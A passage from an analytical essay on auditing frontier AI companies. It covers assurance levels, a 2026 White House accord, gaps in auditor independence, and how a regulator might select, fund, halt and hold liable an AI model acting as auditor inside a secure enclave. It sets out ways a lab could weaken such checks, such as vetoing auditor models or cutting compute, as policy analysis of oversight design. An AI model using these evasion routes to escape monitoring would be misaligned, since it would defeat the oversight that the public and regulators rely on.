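*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for comparing audits. The lowest, AAL-1, covers audits of particular systems over a limited period. The highest, AAL-4, requires continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Audits at higher levels depend less on trusting the company's claims. The table sorts the arrangements so far roughly by this principle, without assigning them levels.

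| Access | What the auditor can support | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to a finished model | The model passed these tests | How the lab trained it and uses it internally |
| Internal models and written answers, as in METR's exercise of early 2026 | How those models behave, and what the company reports about its practices | Whether the answers are true and complete |
| Selected records and staff for a limited time, as in OpenAI's pilots | Findings about one training run or one set of tests | Other runs, and anything that happens after the visit |
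| Access close to an employee's, as at Anthropic | A second opinion on the company's own assessment of its risks | Whether readers who saw the redacted evidence would agree |
| Continuous access to all systems, with independent checks on the records | The company is keeping to its rules now | Faults that nobody yet recognises as faults |

No company has yet accepted anything like the arrangement in the last row. A weekly check in an enclave is continuous, unlike the human visits, but it covers only one question about one set of systems. The auditor's ability to read every line of code therefore doesn't justify giving the check a high level of assurance.

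### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers that companies should have under the accord: internal controls on their frontier models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

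The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. It originally contained no dates, but in early December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. It must have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and should aim to convene the board committee by then. None of these dates is a deadline for the auditors to finish anything. An auditor who starts in December may also have to wait a month for the standards against which to judge the controls.

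A larger gap concerns the word "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter qualifications. In Federal News Network's commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another professional auditor also calls for rules, partly to protect careful auditors from cheaper competitors who skip the work.

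Both have a commercial interest in the problem they describe, but the problem is real. OpenAI presents its pilots as part of its commitments under the accord. One of the four groups, Goodfire, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. According to a news report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly refused. Goodfire's work may be excellent, but Mowshowitz thinks it closely resembles contract work, and the accord has no rule for distinguishing contract work from an audit.

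An AI auditor would make this loophole easier to use. A lab could hire a small firm, have it run the lab's own model over records the lab had picked, and announce that an external auditor had found no problems. A secure enclave and a perfect attestation would not prevent this, because they would only prove which model ran, and the lab would still have chosen it.

### Seven decisions

Transluce's published terms show how OpenAI's pilot handles most of these choices. The last column suggests how a regulator might handle them for an AI auditor.

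| Decision | Transluce at OpenAI | A rule for an AI auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | OpenAI must approve the staff | The regulator draws a model at random after the lab has removed a few |
| Who sets the questions? | Both agree the scope, and OpenAI decides on further access | Human evaluators write them, and the lab may object only to leaks |
| Who pays? | OpenAI covers computing and workspace, but pays no fee | All labs pay into a common fund |
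| Who runs the hardware? | OpenAI | A host that both sides accept |
| Who receives the answer? | The public gets a report with possible redactions, and a board committee gets all of it | The regulator gets the short answer, and the board committee the explanation |
| Who can halt or appeal? | OpenAI's executives and the board committee hear disputes | Either side can appeal, and the regulator publishes any missing answer |
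| Who is liable? | Not stated | The organisation that signs the finding |

OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and a lab will want similar powers over an auditor model. How much this weakens the audit depends on how many models the lab can reject. Suppose seven models are approved, four of them would catch a certain fault, and the lab knows which four from testing them privately. If the lab chooses the auditor, it will avoid those four. If the regulator draws one at random, the chance of catching the fault is 57%. If the lab can first remove two models, it will remove two of the four, and the chance falls to 40%. With only one veto, the chance would be 50%, and the regulator could require the lab to give a reason for using it.

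One of Apollo Research's terms would be worth copying for the questions. It lets OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. A lab could likewise reject a question because it would expose a secret, but not because it might embarrass the lab, and an arbitrator could decide which reason applied. If the regulator also published the number of rejected questions, as Transluce plans to do with refused access, a lab that rejected everything would at least look evasive.

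METR and Transluce avoid fees from the labs they examine but accept free computing from them. A lab that pays the computing bill can make an audit shallower by cutting the allowance, without changing the question or the model. If the labs paid into a common fund instead, the regulator could set the allowance before the audit, and no lab could reward or punish its own auditor.

A sealed audit can give different people different amounts of information. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may also hear disputes. An AI auditor could likewise send its full explanation to a lab's own board while the gate passes one bit to the regulator. Directors may already see the company's secrets, so what they receive needn't count against the leakage budget. Sending them the explanation helps only if they are willing to act on bad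 news.

Someone also has to be able to stop an auditor that has gone wrong, perhaps because an attacker has broken the enclave. The lab will want that power and could misuse it by stopping the auditor just before it answers "yes". Letting either side halt a run is reasonable if everyone can see that no answer was given and who stopped the run. A halt, like a crash, would count as one more permitted answer in the leakage budget.

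Liability influences the answer itself. An AI system can't pay damages, so the organisation that signs the finding would have to. Suppose a false alarm costs that organisation A and a missed violation costs it M. It does best to report a violation whenever the auditor puts the probability of one above

A / (A + M).

If a miss costs the organisation ten times as much as a false alarm, the reporting threshold is 1/11, about 9%, and labs will have to contest many weak accusations. If the organisation pays only for false alarms, the threshold rises to 100%, and it will hardly ever report anything. Ordinary lawsuits would push the threshold up, because a lab knows at once that a "yes" has harmed it, while the people harmed by a false "no" may never learn that there was an audit. A regulator could correct this by setting the threshold itself and making the signer liable for departing from it. If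 the auditor errs because the lab supplied false records, the lab should pay.
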